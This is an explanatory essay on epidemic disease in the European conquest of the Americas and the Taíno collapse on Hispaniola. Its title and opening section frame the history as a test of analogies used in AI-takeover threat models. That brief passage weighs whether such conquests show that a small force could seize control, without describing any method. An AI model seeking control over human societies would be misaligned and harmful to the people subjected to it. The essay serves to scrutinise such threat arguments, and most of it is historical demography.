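# Epidemic disease as an unplanned advantage in conquest, and what it means for AI takeover analogies

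## What does it mean to say that disease helped win a conquest?

From 1492 until the early twentieth century, European ships carried smallpox, measles, influenza and other infections to the Americas, Australia and the Pacific islands, where people had no previous exposure to them. The resulting epidemics were among the deadliest in recorded history. Over the same period, European states took control of nearly all of these lands, sometimes starting with a few hundred soldiers. Historians have long argued about how much of this conquest the epidemics explain. The colonisers neither designed nor controlled most of the outbreaks, so if disease helped them, it was an unplanned advantage.

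Some people who think about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human societies against human wishes, cite these conquests as proof that a small force can subdue a far larger society. If smallpox was a major reason the conquerors won, the conquests are weaker evidence of what skill and technology can achieve alone, and an AI might have no comparable advantage.

### The diseases

The geographer Jared Diamond's 1992 Discover article, *The Arrow of Disease*, ranks smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus as the worst killers in the Americas, followed closely by whooping cough, plague, diphtheria, mumps, malaria and yellow fever. Syphilis is the only major disease that may have travelled from the Americas to Europe, and its origin is still disputed. Smallpox reached the Americas in the sixteenth century but did not reach Australia until the eighteenth, according to the National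 Library of Medicine's *The Threat*. On Pacific islands such as Hawaii and Tahiti, smallpox caused disastrous epidemics and then died out.

Smallpox is the most important disease in arguments about conquest. The World Health Organization's guide *What is smallpox?* describes a virus that passed from person to person, mainly in droplets of saliva on the breath. Infected people had few or no symptoms for 7 to 17 days. They became infectious when the fever began, two or three days before the rash. Because most patients were in bed by then, the virus spread chiefly to family and friends, and more slowly than measles. But an infected traveller could go a long way before falling ill, so smallpox could reach a district that no European had yet seen.

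WHO puts the case fatality rate of smallpox, the share of infected people who die, at up to 30%. The rate varied widely with circumstances. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, a history of the disease and of the campaign that ended it, reports that in Bangladesh in 1972–73, 51% of patients died in a city hospital, which tended to receive the worst cases, and 21% died in a rural district where surveillance teams looked for every case. *The Epidemiology of Smallpox*, a chapter of the same work, reports that first epidemics among subsistence farmers often killed a larger share than the disease normally did in Asia, because so many people fell ill at once that social life broke down and the survivors starved.

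People who recovered from smallpox were usually immune for life. A doctor in Madras recorded about one repeat attack for every thousand cases. A Spaniard who had survived smallpox as a child could therefore live through an epidemic in Mexico with almost no risk, while the people around him, young and old, had no such protection.

The main dates are these:

- 1492: Christopher Columbus reaches the Caribbean.
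- 1518: The first smallpox epidemics strike the Caribbean islands, on the dating of Livi‐Bacci (2006), in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest*.
- 1519–21: Hernán Cortés lands in Mexico with about 600 men. Smallpox arrives in 1520, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, falls in 1521.
- About 1524: An epidemic, usually identified as smallpox, reaches the Inca Empire overland. Francisco Pizarro confronts the Inca emperor Atahuallpa in 1532 and enters Cuzco, the capital, in 1533.
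- 1713: Laundry from a ship brings smallpox ashore at Cape Town.
- 1789: An epidemic, probably of smallpox, breaks out among Aboriginal people around the new British settlement at Sydney. Another follows in south-eastern Australia in 1829–31.
- 1837: A steamboat carries smallpox up the Missouri River to the Mandan people. One village of 2,000 has fewer than 40 inhabitants left within weeks.
- 1875: Measles kills some 40,000 people in Fiji, by an estimate that Hektoen International prints with a warning that such figures are approximate.
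- 1918–19: Pandemic influenza kills at least 50 million people worldwide, Pacific islanders among them.

### The classic thesis

Two American historians gave the argument its modern form in 1976. William McNeill published *Plagues and Peoples*, a history of the world told through infection, and Alfred Crosby published an article on what he called virgin-soil epidemics. He defined these as outbreaks of a disease that is entirely new to a population, whose members are "immunologically almost defenseless" as a result. The historian David S. Jones quotes this definition in a later review of the debate. In such outbreaks, adults catch the disease as well as children.

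McNeill argued that trade and war had joined the peoples of Europe, Asia and North Africa into a single pool of infection. Each new disease did terrible damage when it first arrived. Where populations were large enough to keep it in circulation, it then became a childhood illness that most adults had already survived. A people with that history was dangerous to any people without it, whether or not it meant harm. The sociologist Johan Goudsblom (2021), in *Foreword to William H. McNeill (1986) De pest in de geschiedenis*, wrote that McNeill wanted to explain how 600 men could defeat the Aztec Empire. The answer was that Cortés had "an ally invisible to friend and foe alike". McNeill also stressed morale, since the Aztecs could see that the sickness killed them and spared their enemies. The New York Review of Books reported in September 1976 his view that Cortés could never have won without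 the disease and its effect on morale.

The thesis replaced an older story that portrayed the Aztecs and Incas as credulous and attributed their defeat to superior weapons and generalship. Crosby had emphasized hunger and social breakdown as well as the lack of immunity. Many later writers left out hunger and social breakdown, and Jones criticizes them for this.

Diamond brought the argument to a mass audience, first in the Discover article and then in the book *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, and added an explanation of why the germs spread in only one direction. In his account, the great epidemic diseases descend from diseases of herd animals and need large, dense human populations to survive. Eurasia had many cattle, pigs and sheep, and its cities had traded with one another for centuries. The Americas also had big cities, but only five domesticated animals, none of them a likely source of such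 diseases. Diamond estimates that the germs killed about 95% of the Indigenous population after contact. They gave Cortés a decisive advantage in 1521, and they killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. *Born to Die* (Noble David Cook, 1998) makes about the strongest version of the argument, that a few hundred Europeans destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires and that their most important weapons were diseases they did not know they were using.

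### How many people were there to lose?

Any claim that 90% or 95% of a population died needs a starting figure, and nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492. *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650* (Newson 1993) reports twentieth-century estimates ranging from the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber's 8.4 million, published in 1939, to the 90 to 112.5 million that Henry Dobyns proposed in 1966. Newson thought William Denevan's 1992 estimate of 53.9 million, which rests on many regional studies, was the most likely to win general support. Newson puts the population in 1650 at about 5.6 million, which implies a decline of about a third from Kroeber's figure, 90% from Denevan's, and as much as 95% from Dobyns's.

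| Estimate for 1492 | Population | Fall by 1650 | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroeber | 8.4 million | 33% | 0.3% |
| Denevan | 53.9 million | 90% | 1.4% |
| Dobyns (upper figure) | 112.5 million | 95% | 1.9% |

War, forced labour and some sickness might account for the whole population loss if Kroeber's estimate is right, but they look inadequate if Dobyns's higher estimate is. Newson remarks that as estimates rose, historians looked for catastrophic explanations and paid less attention to slower causes, such as falling births.

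These population estimates are partly circular. Kroeber and other sceptics gave epidemics little weight and dismissed early Spanish accounts as exaggerated, so they arrived at low totals. Dobyns arrived at high totals by multiplying the population at its lowest point, about 4.5 million, by 20 or 25, ratios he supported with the death tolls of well-recorded epidemics among people without immunity. His totals already assume that disease was devastating, so they cannot be independent evidence that it was. A high total also does not show that disease alone caused the losses. *Aboriginal New World epidemiology and medical care*, a 1976 article that favours the high range, attributes them to a combination of disease, war, slavery and cultural disruption.

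A population can collapse without one great plague, because small yearly losses add up. Newson points out that a population shrinking by 1% a year halves in seventy years. A fall of 90% over a century and a half could come from a few terrible epidemics, or from repeated smaller ones among people who were also overworked, underfed and having fewer children, and the totals alone are not enough to determine which happened.

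### Conquest, depopulation and replacement

Much of the popular literature treats conquest, depopulation and replacement as a single outcome. Conquest means taking political control. Depopulation is a lasting fall in a people's numbers, whether through deaths, fewer births, flight or absorption into other groups. Replacement happens when settlers, or labourers they bring in, become most of the population. Diamond, for example, asks as a single question why Europeans "conquered and depopulated" the New World, and ends with how so few immigrants came to conquer and ultimately supplant its people.

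Conquest, depopulation and population replacement do not always happen together. Central Mexico had conquest and depopulation but only limited replacement. It lost its independence in 1521, when millions of Indigenous people still lived there. Their number then fell for a century, to about 1 million from a disputed starting point of 10 to 25 million, but they remained numerous in the highlands and began to recover in the 1620s and 1630s. In the Caribbean islands, the original population nearly disappeared, and enslaved Africans replaced it as the labour force. According to Diamond, the lower Mississippi valley had depopulation without conquest. The Spanish explorer Hernando de Soto passed populous towns there in the 1540s, and nearly all of them had gone by the time French settlers arrived a century and a half later.

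Replacement also depended on things other than germs. In the modern Americas, people of European descent predominate in the temperate south, and people of African and mixed descent along the tropical coasts. *Biological Exchanges* (1993) attributes this pattern partly to newcomers' better survival of the introduced diseases, but also to how many Indigenous people originally lived in each region and how many enslaved Africans the colonists brought there.

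Writers who confuse the outcomes can end up explaining a victory by deaths that came after it. Goudsblom's foreword moves from Cortés's triumph to a fall in Mexico's population from 30 million in 1519 to 3 million in 1568. The New York Review of Books likewise describes the losses of the whole sixteenth century and then states that Cortés could not have won "but for this staggering demographic collapse". Most of the collapse came after Tenochtitlan surrendered. Only the epidemic of 1520 came early enough to help Cortés take the city, so the argument about Mexico has to establish the effects of that epidemic.

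### Four tests

A good place to start is whether the epidemic struck before or after the invaders took control, because dates are often the best-recorded part of a case. An epidemic that struck afterward cannot have helped them take control. It may have helped them keep it by leaving fewer people able to rebel, but that is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

Disease helps one side win a conquest only if it strikes the other side harder. This epidemic asymmetry, the difference in how severely the same diseases struck colonisers and colonised, is a matter of degree. When smallpox reached Cape Town in 1713, it entered nearly every settler household, but many Dutch adults, unlike the local Khoikhoi, had survived it in childhood. Whole Khoikhoi clans died. Elsewhere the asymmetry worked against the invaders, and Diamond mentions in passing that disease killed would-be conquerors in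 tropical Africa and Asia.

Disease can help a conquest whether or not anyone intended it to. A commander who spreads an infection on purpose is using it as a weapon, but most colonisers had no such plan and did not really understand contagion. Opportunism falls between the two. Pizarro did nothing to bring the epidemic to Peru, but he knew how to use the civil war that followed it. The distinction affects both blame and what a case can teach, since nobody can count on repeating a stroke of luck.

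The hardest question by far is whether the conquest would have failed without disease, and a case can pass the other three and still fail this one. Disease may have been a force multiplier, meaning that it let a force achieve what would otherwise take a much larger one, without being indispensable. Suppose that without smallpox Cortés would have needed two more years and another thousand men. The epidemic would then have helped him greatly, but Mexico would have fallen anyway. McNeill thought that it would not have fallen. Diamond was more guarded about the Americas as a whole and wrote that without European germs such conquests "might have been impossible". Even a very large death toll is consistent with either view, so better evidence is how the invaders were faring before the epidemic, how many local allies fought beside them, and what happened to similar expeditions against people who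 did not fall ill.

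## Why can a newly introduced disease kill so many people?

The death toll of an epidemic is the product of three quantities:

deaths = population × attack rate × case fatality rate

The attack rate is the share of a population that catches a disease during an outbreak. If smallpox infects 90% of a town of 1,000 people and kills 30% of those infected, 270 people die.

Accounts of virgin-soil epidemics often merge the claim that almost everyone caught the disease with the claim that those who caught it were unusually likely to die. Lack of previous exposure is enough to explain a very high attack rate, but a very high case fatality rate is harder to explain. Most of the dispute about "immunity" is about the case fatality rate.

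### How many people catch it

Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by its basic reproduction number, R0. This is the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody has any immunity. If an epidemic runs its course unchecked, the attack rate follows from R0 through the final-size equation:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

Here z is the attack rate, a fraction between 0 and 1, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. In a population of N people, zN catch the disease, and each of them has on average R0 contacts close enough to pass it on. The total is R0 × zN such contacts, or R0 × z per member of the population. If these contacts are spread at random across the population, the probability that a given person has none is exp(−R0 z). People with none escape the disease, and they are a share 1 − z of the population, so 1 − z = exp(−R0 z).

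Because z appears on both sides of the equation, it is easiest to find by trial and error. With R0 = 5, a plausible figure for smallpox, z = 0.993 works because exp(−4.965) is about 0.007, and 1 − 0.007 is 0.993. This means about 99% of the population falls ill. With R0 = 1.5, the answer is about 58%, so even a disease that spreads rather poorly can reach more than half of a population without immunity.

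A newly introduced disease can also spread quickly. Each round of smallpox infection takes a little over two weeks. If each patient infects five others, one sick traveller leads to 5 cases, then 25, 125, 625 and 3,125. At that rate, smallpox spreads through a town of a few thousand people in about three months.

Previous exposure makes an enormous difference. Take two towns of 1,000 people, with the same virus, an R0 of 5 and a case fatality rate of 30%. In one of them nobody has had smallpox, so about 993 people catch it and 298 die. In the other, 70% of the people survived smallpox earlier in life. A patient there can infect only the remaining 30% of contacts, which means 1.5 new cases on average instead of 5. About 58% of the 300 susceptible people fall ill, and the town has 175 patients and about 52 deaths. The unexposed town loses nearly six times as many people, although its inhabitants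 have the same genes, food and nurses. It also loses farmers, soldiers and rulers, whereas most of the dead in the other town are children. (The other town paid for its protection earlier, with the children who died in previous outbreaks.)

The final-size equation holds only if people mix evenly, so that a patient is as likely to infect a stranger fifty miles away as a neighbour. This is nearly true within a single village, but not across hundreds of separate ones. The demographer Livi Bacci therefore doubts, in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe* (2003), that smallpox ever infected everyone in a large territory. If an epidemic reaches half the villages in a region, infects 95% of the people in each and kills 40% of its patients, the infected villages lose 38% of their people but the region loses 19%. An accurate eyewitness report from one of those villages would therefore give a death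 rate twice the region's.

The season can also matter. The Swampy Cree and Métis community at Norway House, a fur-trading post in Manitoba, gathered in summer and dispersed in winter. *The design and use of an agent-based model* includes this pattern in a simulation of the 1918 influenza there. People fleeing an outbreak can spread it to places that distance had protected. Among the Yanomami of the forests on the Brazil-Venezuela border, frightened people escaping a measles outbreak carried it upriver, according to the World Rainforest Movement's *La fumee du metal*. During another measles outbreak, in 1968, missionaries at Toototobi let nobody leave the settlement and turned visitors back on the trail. In a letter in the archived document *Darkness in El Dorado Controversy*, one of the missionaries credits these restrictions with keeping deaths to seventeen.

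R0 therefore depends partly on how people live, and it varies even for one virus. *Population-level differences in disease transmission* (Elderd, Dwyer and Dukic, 2013) analysed several smallpox epidemics together and found that R0 differed between populations. It suggests that genes, social structure or the availability of food and water may explain some of the variation.

### What "no immunity" can mean

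The phrase is wrong if taken literally. Jones points out that all humans, except those born with rare immune disorders, can mount a powerful defence against viruses and bacteria, including ones they have never encountered. Indigenous Americans may still have had weaker protection than Europeans, and this could have come from either of two sources.

Inherited resistance comes from genes and can spread through natural selection over many generations, while acquired immunity comes from surviving an infection. The body makes millions of different antibodies more or less at random, and after an infection it can much more quickly produce the ones that fit that microbe. Parents do not pass acquired immunity on in their genes, although mothers give babies some temporary antibodies through the placenta and breast milk. Spaniards who had survived smallpox had acquired immunity, but it is far less clear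 whether they also had inherited resistance.

Jones examines five possible weaknesses: a lack of specific resistance genes, a general immune deficiency, too little genetic variety, a lack of acquired immunity, and the effect of several infections at once.

Europeans could plausibly have had resistance genes, because such genes exist. The best known is sickle-cell trait, which protects against malaria. But if a study of smallpox in India is right, blood type should have helped Indigenous Americans, nearly all of whom have type O. The study followed children in an outbreak with a case fatality rate of 52%. Those with type A blood were seven times as likely as others to catch the disease and twice as likely to die of it. Diamond cited this as a sign that epidemics had shaped human evolution.

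The evidence for genetic susceptibility is stronger for tuberculosis. It spread among the Yanomami at an unusually high rate, and tests showed a weak response from the immune cells that fight it. In one Indigenous family in Canada, a particular gene variant was associated with a tenfold increase in risk. But parasites could also explain the Yanomami results, since the Yanomami carry many of them and a heavy load can weaken the same part of the immune system. Tuberculosis also existed in the Americas before Columbus, so it is a poor model for a new disease.

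Jones doubts that Europeans had enough time to evolve much resistance. Smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century AD, and plague struck in the fourteenth. This argument is good for plague but less conclusive for smallpox, because thirteen centuries is about fifty generations, and a gene that noticeably improved a child's chances of surviving a common disease could spread widely in that time. Jones's stronger objection is that researchers have not documented any difference between peoples in inherited susceptibility to smallpox.

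A measles outbreak came closer to a direct test. The geneticist James Neel was working among the Yanomami when measles first reached them in 1968. Many people died, but Neel found no evidence of an innate weakness. He thought that with comparable care, the death rate would have been little higher than among equally unexposed Europeans. Pharmafile's *Measles outbreak threatens to decimate isolated Amazonian tribe in Venezuela and Brazil* gives the case fatality rate in the 1960s outbreak as 9%. The immunologist Francis Black later found that the Yanomami and other isolated Amazonian peoples responded normally to measles and to vaccines against diseases including mumps and yellow fever. There is some contrary evidence in *Intensified Reactions to Measles Vaccine in Unexposed Populations of American Indians* (1971), which reviewed the theory of special susceptibility after unusually strong reactions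 to the vaccine. Those reactions could be a sign of a biological difference, but they are weak evidence that the disease itself would cause a high death rate.

Modern genetics has not resolved the question. Castro e Silva, Nunes and colleagues sequenced 128 genomes from 45 peoples in Latin America and looked for traces of natural selection (*The evolutionary history and unique genetic diversity of Indigenous Americans*, 2026). They identified 12 candidate regions, several of which contain immune genes, including one involved in responses to viruses. This fits badly with the old view that the Americas had almost no disease. But the study did not test resistance to smallpox or measles, and it cannot show whether Europeans had protective genes that Indigenous Americans lacked.

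A general immune deficiency is the least likely of the five explanations. A severe inherited immune disorder is unusually common among the Navajo and the Jicarilla Apache, and without intensive treatment it kills most affected children within a few years. But the disorder is not widespread among other Indigenous peoples, and it may have become more common by chance in the small groups that survived the population collapse. Black's vaccine results are also evidence against a general deficiency.

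Black favoured genetic uniformity as the explanation. Human cells display fragments of invading microbes on their surface, using molecules that vary from person to person, and immune cells attack cells whose fragments they recognise. Measles can adapt to one patient's set of these molecules. If the next patient has a similar set, the virus is already adapted and does more harm. Indigenous Americans have comparatively few variants of these molecules, so on Black's hypothesis measles could become more dangerous as it spread through a village, even though no individual had a defective gene.

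Black's mechanism is reasonable, but its effect on past epidemics is speculation, and the 2026 genomes complicate the argument. They are less diverse overall than genomes from other continents, but they also contain many long stretches in which the copies inherited from both parents are identical, a sign of recent inbreeding. Castro e Silva and colleagues attribute the excess of these stretches to population collapse and isolation after colonisation. Some of the uniformity in living peoples therefore probably resulted from the catastrophe, and measuring it today may exaggerate how uniform their ancestors were. The peoples of central and southern Mexico are among the least inbred in the study, yet Mexico's losses were among the worst. This is only indirect evidence against Black, because inbreeding across the whole genome doesn't measure variety in the molecules he had in mind.

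Lack of acquired immunity has much better support, and some of the best evidence comes from Europeans. The US National Academies estimate that smallpox needs at least 200,000 susceptible people to circulate permanently. Iceland had only about 50,000 inhabitants, so smallpox died out there between outbreaks. When it returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 people in a single year, or 36% of the population. In the eighteenth century, smallpox also killed unusually large shares of the people in Boston and elsewhere in the British colonies, where it arrived only occasionally.

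The Icelandic figure implies a case fatality rate of at least 36%, even if the whole population caught the disease. That is above WHO's upper figure of 30% for smallpox. European ancestry evidently gave the Icelanders little protection. Scattered settlement may not limit an epidemic much either. Icelanders lived mostly on isolated farms, yet even if half of all patients died, smallpox must have infected 72% of the population.

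Acquired immunity still cannot explain everything, because it gives lasting protection against only a few infections, such as smallpox and measles. Influenza changes and can infect the same person repeatedly, and most bacterial diseases leave little immunity. Jones suspects that ordinary pneumonia and diarrhoea, which the records mention less often than smallpox, may have caused a large share of the deaths. Europeans would have had no special protection against these illnesses.

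New diseases such as smallpox, measles and influenza also often circulated together, and a person could have more than one at once. Measles suppresses the immune system for a while, leaving patients more vulnerable to tuberculosis and other infections. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, a well-documented case of combined infection, viral and bacterial pneumonia together killed more people than either would have alone. Nobody knows how large this effect was in the early epidemics in the Americas.

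Scientists will probably never be able to measure properly how much genetics contributed to the death toll, because Europeans and Indigenous Americans had been mixing for centuries before scientists could study them, and very few peoples remain who have had no contact with outsiders.

### When everyone is ill at once

The formula for deaths treats the attack rate and the case fatality rate as separate numbers, but in practice a high attack rate raises the case fatality rate. If 20% of a village is ill at once, there are four healthy people for each patient. At 60%, there are only two for every three patients, and the healthy also have to fetch water, cook, look after small children and work in the fields. Patients who might have recovered die of thirst, cold or hunger.

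In a town with regular smallpox outbreaks, most adults are immune and can nurse the children. Where the disease is new, parents and children fall ill at the same time. Many newly introduced diseases are also more severe in adults than in children, so the epidemic kills a disproportionate number of the people who produce food.

The World Rainforest Movement describes this happening among the Yanomami. Fever left whole villages lying in their hammocks, unable to hunt or harvest their gardens, and eventually too demoralised to collect firewood or water from streams. Pneumonia followed. Some villages lost as much as a third of their people in one epidemic. That is far more than the 9% of patients who died in the 1960s, although these were different outbreaks and care was not the only thing that varied. Latin America Bureau's *The measles from the time of my grandfather* draws on memories of the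 1954 measles epidemic in the Upper Xingu, another part of the Brazilian Amazon, and reports that outside help mattered there too, above all food but also medical aid.

Hunger makes infection worse even when there is somebody to nurse the sick. A lack of protein weakens antibodies and immune cells. Some vitamin deficiencies damage the skin, the body's outer barrier, and a lack of vitamin A makes measles more deadly. Fever increases the body's need for food while taking away the appetite. A village that missed the maize planting or the autumn hunt because of one epidemic would be underfed when the next one arrived.

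Many people were badly nourished before any European landed. Jones cites skeletal studies that put life expectancy in Mesoamerican cities at 21 to 26 years, about as low as in medieval European cities. War, displacement and the loss of land then made matters worse. In one of the most famous cases, smallpox nearly destroyed the Mandan in 1837. They had been short of food since the previous winter, which reduced their chances of recovery, and cold rain was keeping them in crowded lodges when the virus came, which increased their exposure. A doctor who studied the 1875 measles epidemic in Fiji also blamed a lack of food and care.

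Bad conditions could produce similar death rates among people of European descent. Smallpox killed nearly 40% of infected Union soldiers in the American Civil War. Measles killed more than 20% of infected soldiers in that war and 40% during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, far above the rate Pharmafile gives for the Yanomami. At Jamestown, the first lasting English settlement in Virginia, malnutrition and disease killed 80% of the colonists between 1607 and 1625. A high case fatality rate therefore does not prove a genetic difference, though these figures do not rule one out.

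The losses also varied greatly among Indigenous peoples. Newson's figures, which Jones reproduces, imply that the population fell by about 98% on the Peruvian coast and about 71% in the highlands. Genetic differences are unlikely to explain this gap. Altitude affects which diseases thrive, and colonial rule was harsher in some places than in others. But even the highlands lost about 71% of their people, so it is reasonable to ask whether some shared weakness contributed to the losses in both regions. Jones accepts that the evidence is compatible with that explanation, and equally with a shared experience of hunger and upheaval.

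### Can repeated epidemics remove 90% of a people?

A single smallpox epidemic cannot kill most of a population. Even if everyone caught the disease and half of them died, the other half would be immune for life. Smallpox could return with full force only once enough children had been born.

In Livi Bacci's hypothetical example, smallpox reaches a population of 1,000 for the first time and infects everyone. It returns every ten years and infects everyone born since the last outbreak, who by then make up a third of the population. Between outbreaks, births exactly balance deaths from other causes. If half of those infected die, the first epidemic leaves 500 people, and each later one kills a sixth of the remaining population. If 30% die, the first epidemic leaves 700 people, and each later one kills a tenth.

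| Outbreak | Years since the first | Survivors if 50% of patients die | Survivors if 30% of patients die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 700 |
| 2 | 10 | 417 | 630 |
| 3 | 20 | 347 | 567 |
| 4 | 30 | 289 | 510 |
| 5 | 40 | 241 | 459 |
| 6 | 50 | 201 | 413 |

If half of all patients die, the population falls by 80% after half a century, and a 90% loss takes ten outbreaks over 90 years. If 30% die, the population falls by 59% after half a century, and a 90% loss takes twenty outbreaks over 190 years. (Livi Bacci rounds at each step and gets half-century populations of 202 and 415.)

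Most of these assumptions exaggerate the losses. Smallpox would not reach everyone every time, and Livi Bacci adds that the case fatality rate should fall as the most vulnerable people die. The assumption about births matters even more. If the population grows by 1% a year between outbreaks, it gains about 10% in a decade. At a case fatality rate of 30%, this growth almost makes up for the deaths in each later epidemic, and a population of 1,000 falls to roughly 680 after fifty years instead of 413. At 50%, it falls to about 330 instead of 201.

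A more detailed simulation supports the same conclusion. Thornton, Miller and Warren (1991), in *American Indian Population Recovery Following Smallpox Epidemics*, argued that historians had concentrated on how many people an epidemic killed and neglected what happened to births afterwards. In their simulation, as Livi Bacci reports it, the case fatality rate averaged about 40%, ranging from 20% among those aged 10 to 15 to 60% among those over 50. A second epidemic struck after ten years, and after twenty years the population was 62% of its original size, or 77% if it had an underlying growth rate of 1% a year. The age group most likely to survive was about to start having children, which helped the population recover.

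Smallpox was not the only new disease. On South Pacific islands, recorded mortality from measles ranged from about 3% to 25%, and mortality from influenza was similar. Using the worst figure for each disease, a population that lost half its people to smallpox, then a quarter of the survivors to measles and a quarter of the rest to influenza, with no births in between, would lose 72% of its people, which is still less than 90%. Livi Bacci concedes that one can always imagine a mixture of diseases frequent and deadly enough to destroy any society, but he doubts that this happened.

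We cannot settle the question with models, because their results depend so heavily on their inputs. *Sixteenth-Century Population Collapse in the Basin of Mexico* (Whitmore 1991) used a computer simulation to study how a population responds to many causes of decline at once. Livi Bacci observes that a later version can be adjusted to reproduce either a moderate decline from a small population or a 95% decline from a very large one. Whitmore thought that something in between was more likely.

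A loss of 90–95% from disease alone is therefore possible, but only if epidemics were frequent and unusually deadly for a century or more and the survivors had too few children to replace the dead. Disease can lower births for a time by killing parents and breaking up households. But births usually stay low for several generations only if there is another cause, such as chronic hunger or forced labour that keeps husbands and wives apart.

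For a war of conquest, the first row of the table matters far more than the last. Within months, a new disease could kill a third to a half of a town's people, including soldiers and leaders, and leave most of the survivors too weak to work or fight for several weeks.

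## Why did the Taíno of Hispaniola collapse before smallpox arrived?

Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, was Spain's first colony in the Americas. Its people, the Taíno, lived in villages under hereditary chiefs and grew manioc, a starchy root, as their main crop. Columbus landed there in December 1492 and returned a year later with seventeen ships and about 1,500 settlers. Smallpox broke out in December 1518. By then, by most estimates, more than nine-tenths of the Taíno were gone, although nobody had recorded a great epidemic among them.

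### The counts

Spanish officials had to count the Taíno each time they distributed them under the encomienda, the system that assigned Indigenous people to colonists as forced labourers or payers of tribute. Livi Bacci collects the main figures and estimates that there were 200,000 to 300,000 Taíno in 1492. The table uses the midpoint of that range. About 60,000 remained in 1508, and officials registered fewer than 34,000 in 1510 and just over 26,000 in 1514. *La catastrofe non era un destino* (Livi Bacci, 2005) gives a figure of 12,000 for 1518, just before smallpox arrived.

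| Year | Taíno on Hispaniola | Average loss per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1492 | 250,000 (estimate) | – |
| 1508 | 60,000 | 8.5% |
| 1510 | 34,000 | 25% |
| 1514 | 26,000 | 6.5% |
| 1518, before smallpox | 12,000 | 18% |
| 1519, after smallpox | a few thousand | – |

The Taíno population fell by an average of 13% a year from 1508 to 1514, fast enough to halve it in five years. The rates between individual counts are less reliable. The 1508 figure is a round number from Bartolomé de Las Casas, a settler who became a friar and the Taíno's best-known defender, and the drop in annual losses from 25% to 6.5% probably reflects differences between the counts more than any change on the island. Taíno who fled to the mountains disappeared from the registers without dying, which exaggerates the decline. Colonists also shipped in thousands of captives from the Bahamas, and if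 officials counted them, the figures understate the decline.

In January 1519 the friars who governed Hispaniola wrote to the king that smallpox had killed almost a third of the Taíno and was still killing them. A third of 12,000 is 4,000 people, or less than 2% of a starting population of 250,000. The epidemic also came long after the Spaniards had taken control, so it cannot have helped them conquer the island.

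### How many Taíno were there in 1492?

Modern estimates of Hispaniola's population in 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million. Lovell (2020), in *Columbus and COVID-19*, lists several in between, including 500,000 and 1 million, and notes that they are all based on essentially the same documents.

No count of the Taíno survives from the 1490s. Columbus reportedly gave a figure of 1.1 million to an archbishop, who passed it on to Las Casas. Las Casas's own estimates ranged from 1 million to 3.5 million. Neither man was a neutral witness. Columbus probably wanted to impress his patrons, as the archaeologist William Keegan says in a Florida Museum of Natural History release, and Las Casas wanted to expose Spanish cruelty.

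A historian who distrusts both men can work backwards from the later counts, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of loss. If 60,000 people were left in 1508, a loss of 8.5% a year implies a population of 250,000 in 1492, 16% implies about a million, and 26% implies 8 million. The historian David Henige concluded that the evidence is too poor to support any estimate.

Livi Bacci instead estimated the population from evidence about the island's economy and society. He calculated a ceiling from the main crops, their yields and the largest area the Taíno could plausibly have farmed. He roughly estimated the number of tribute-paying households from the gold tribute that Columbus imposed in 1495–96, and the number of miners, about a third of the able-bodied men, from the output of the mines. He also checked his totals against the ages recorded in 1514.

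Livi Bacci considers a population of 200,000 to 300,000 most probable, and the number of caciques, or chiefs, provides a simple check. Officials listed 362 of them by name in 1514. Because the position was hereditary, he reasons that there were about as many twenty years earlier, each heading a village of several hundred people. His range works out at 550 to 830 people per cacique. Some villages may have disappeared along with their chiefs before 1514, which would make the true total higher. He thinks totals below 100,000 or above 400,000 are much less likely.

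### Confiscated food and labour

Livi Bacci uses a simple model to test whether the colonists' demands could explain the collapse. The model describes the island in 1502, when a new governor, Nicolás de Ovando, arrived with 2,500 colonists. It has 3,000 Spaniards and 150,000 Taíno, half the number Livi Bacci assumes for 1492. Each Taíno produces one ration, exactly what one person needs, so there is no surplus. Each Spaniard grows nothing and eats or wastes three rations.

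The Spaniards therefore consume 9,000 rations, which 9,000 Taíno have to work full-time to grow. These workers eat another 9,000 rations themselves. Livi Bacci divides the total of 18,000 by the needs of the other 141,000 Taíno and gets a burden of 12.8%.

He then adds the gold mines. A third of the adult men, about 12,000 people, dig for gold, and another 12,000 Taíno grow their food. The rations of both groups bring the total to 42,000, and only 117,000 people are left to bear it:

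42,000 / 117,000 = 35.9%

Livi Bacci considers the burden of 12.8% serious and that of 35.9% completely unbearable.

Both percentages are twice what they should be because the calculation counts some of the food twice. The 9,000 Taíno who farm for the Spaniards grow the Spaniards' 9,000 rations, and the 12,000 who farm for the miners grow the miners' 12,000. The remaining 117,000 people have to feed only those 21,000 farmers, who no longer grow food for themselves. They give up 21,000 rations out of 117,000, or 17.9%. Without the mines, the share is 9,000 out of 141,000, or 6.4%.

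The corrected figure may itself be too low, because the model treats a baby and a grown man as equally productive, and the miners were all grown men. Even a permanent cut of 18% is dangerous for people who keep no reserves, and one failed harvest on top of it would kill many of them.

With ten times as many Taíno and the same numbers of Spaniards and miners, Livi Bacci's estimated cut in subsistence falls from 35.9% to 2.9%, and the corrected figure falls to 1.4%. So confiscated food cannot explain the collapse if millions of people lived on Hispaniola. Livi Bacci finds that the same calculation gives no cut in Mexico, where farmers produced a surplus and colonists were a tiny minority. He offers the model only as an illustration, and it cannot prove what happened, but it does show how a few thousand colonists could unintentionally starve the smaller Taíno population.

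### Broken villages and missing children

Witnesses mostly blamed the search for gold and the encomienda, the system that granted Taíno workers to colonists. Taíno miners spent up to ten months a year away from home, badly fed and overworked. The colonists expected to lose their workers at the next distribution, so they had little reason to keep them healthy. Some Taíno killed themselves or died in revolts. Others escaped to the mountains, where food was hard to find.

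The registers of 1514 show some of the disruption. Of the 362 caciques, 30 had come from a different district, and the people of another 37 were assigned to more than one master within the same district. Officials divided the Taíno among 498 encomenderos, and many communities were split as a result.

Spaniards also took Taíno women into their households as wives, servants and concubines. Of the 186 Spaniards who reported where their wives came from in 1514, 65 had wives native to the island. In the colonial towns of Concepción and Puerto Plata, the registered Taíno population had eight women for every ten men. Livi Bacci estimates that this shortage of women reduced those communities' capacity to have children by about a fifth.

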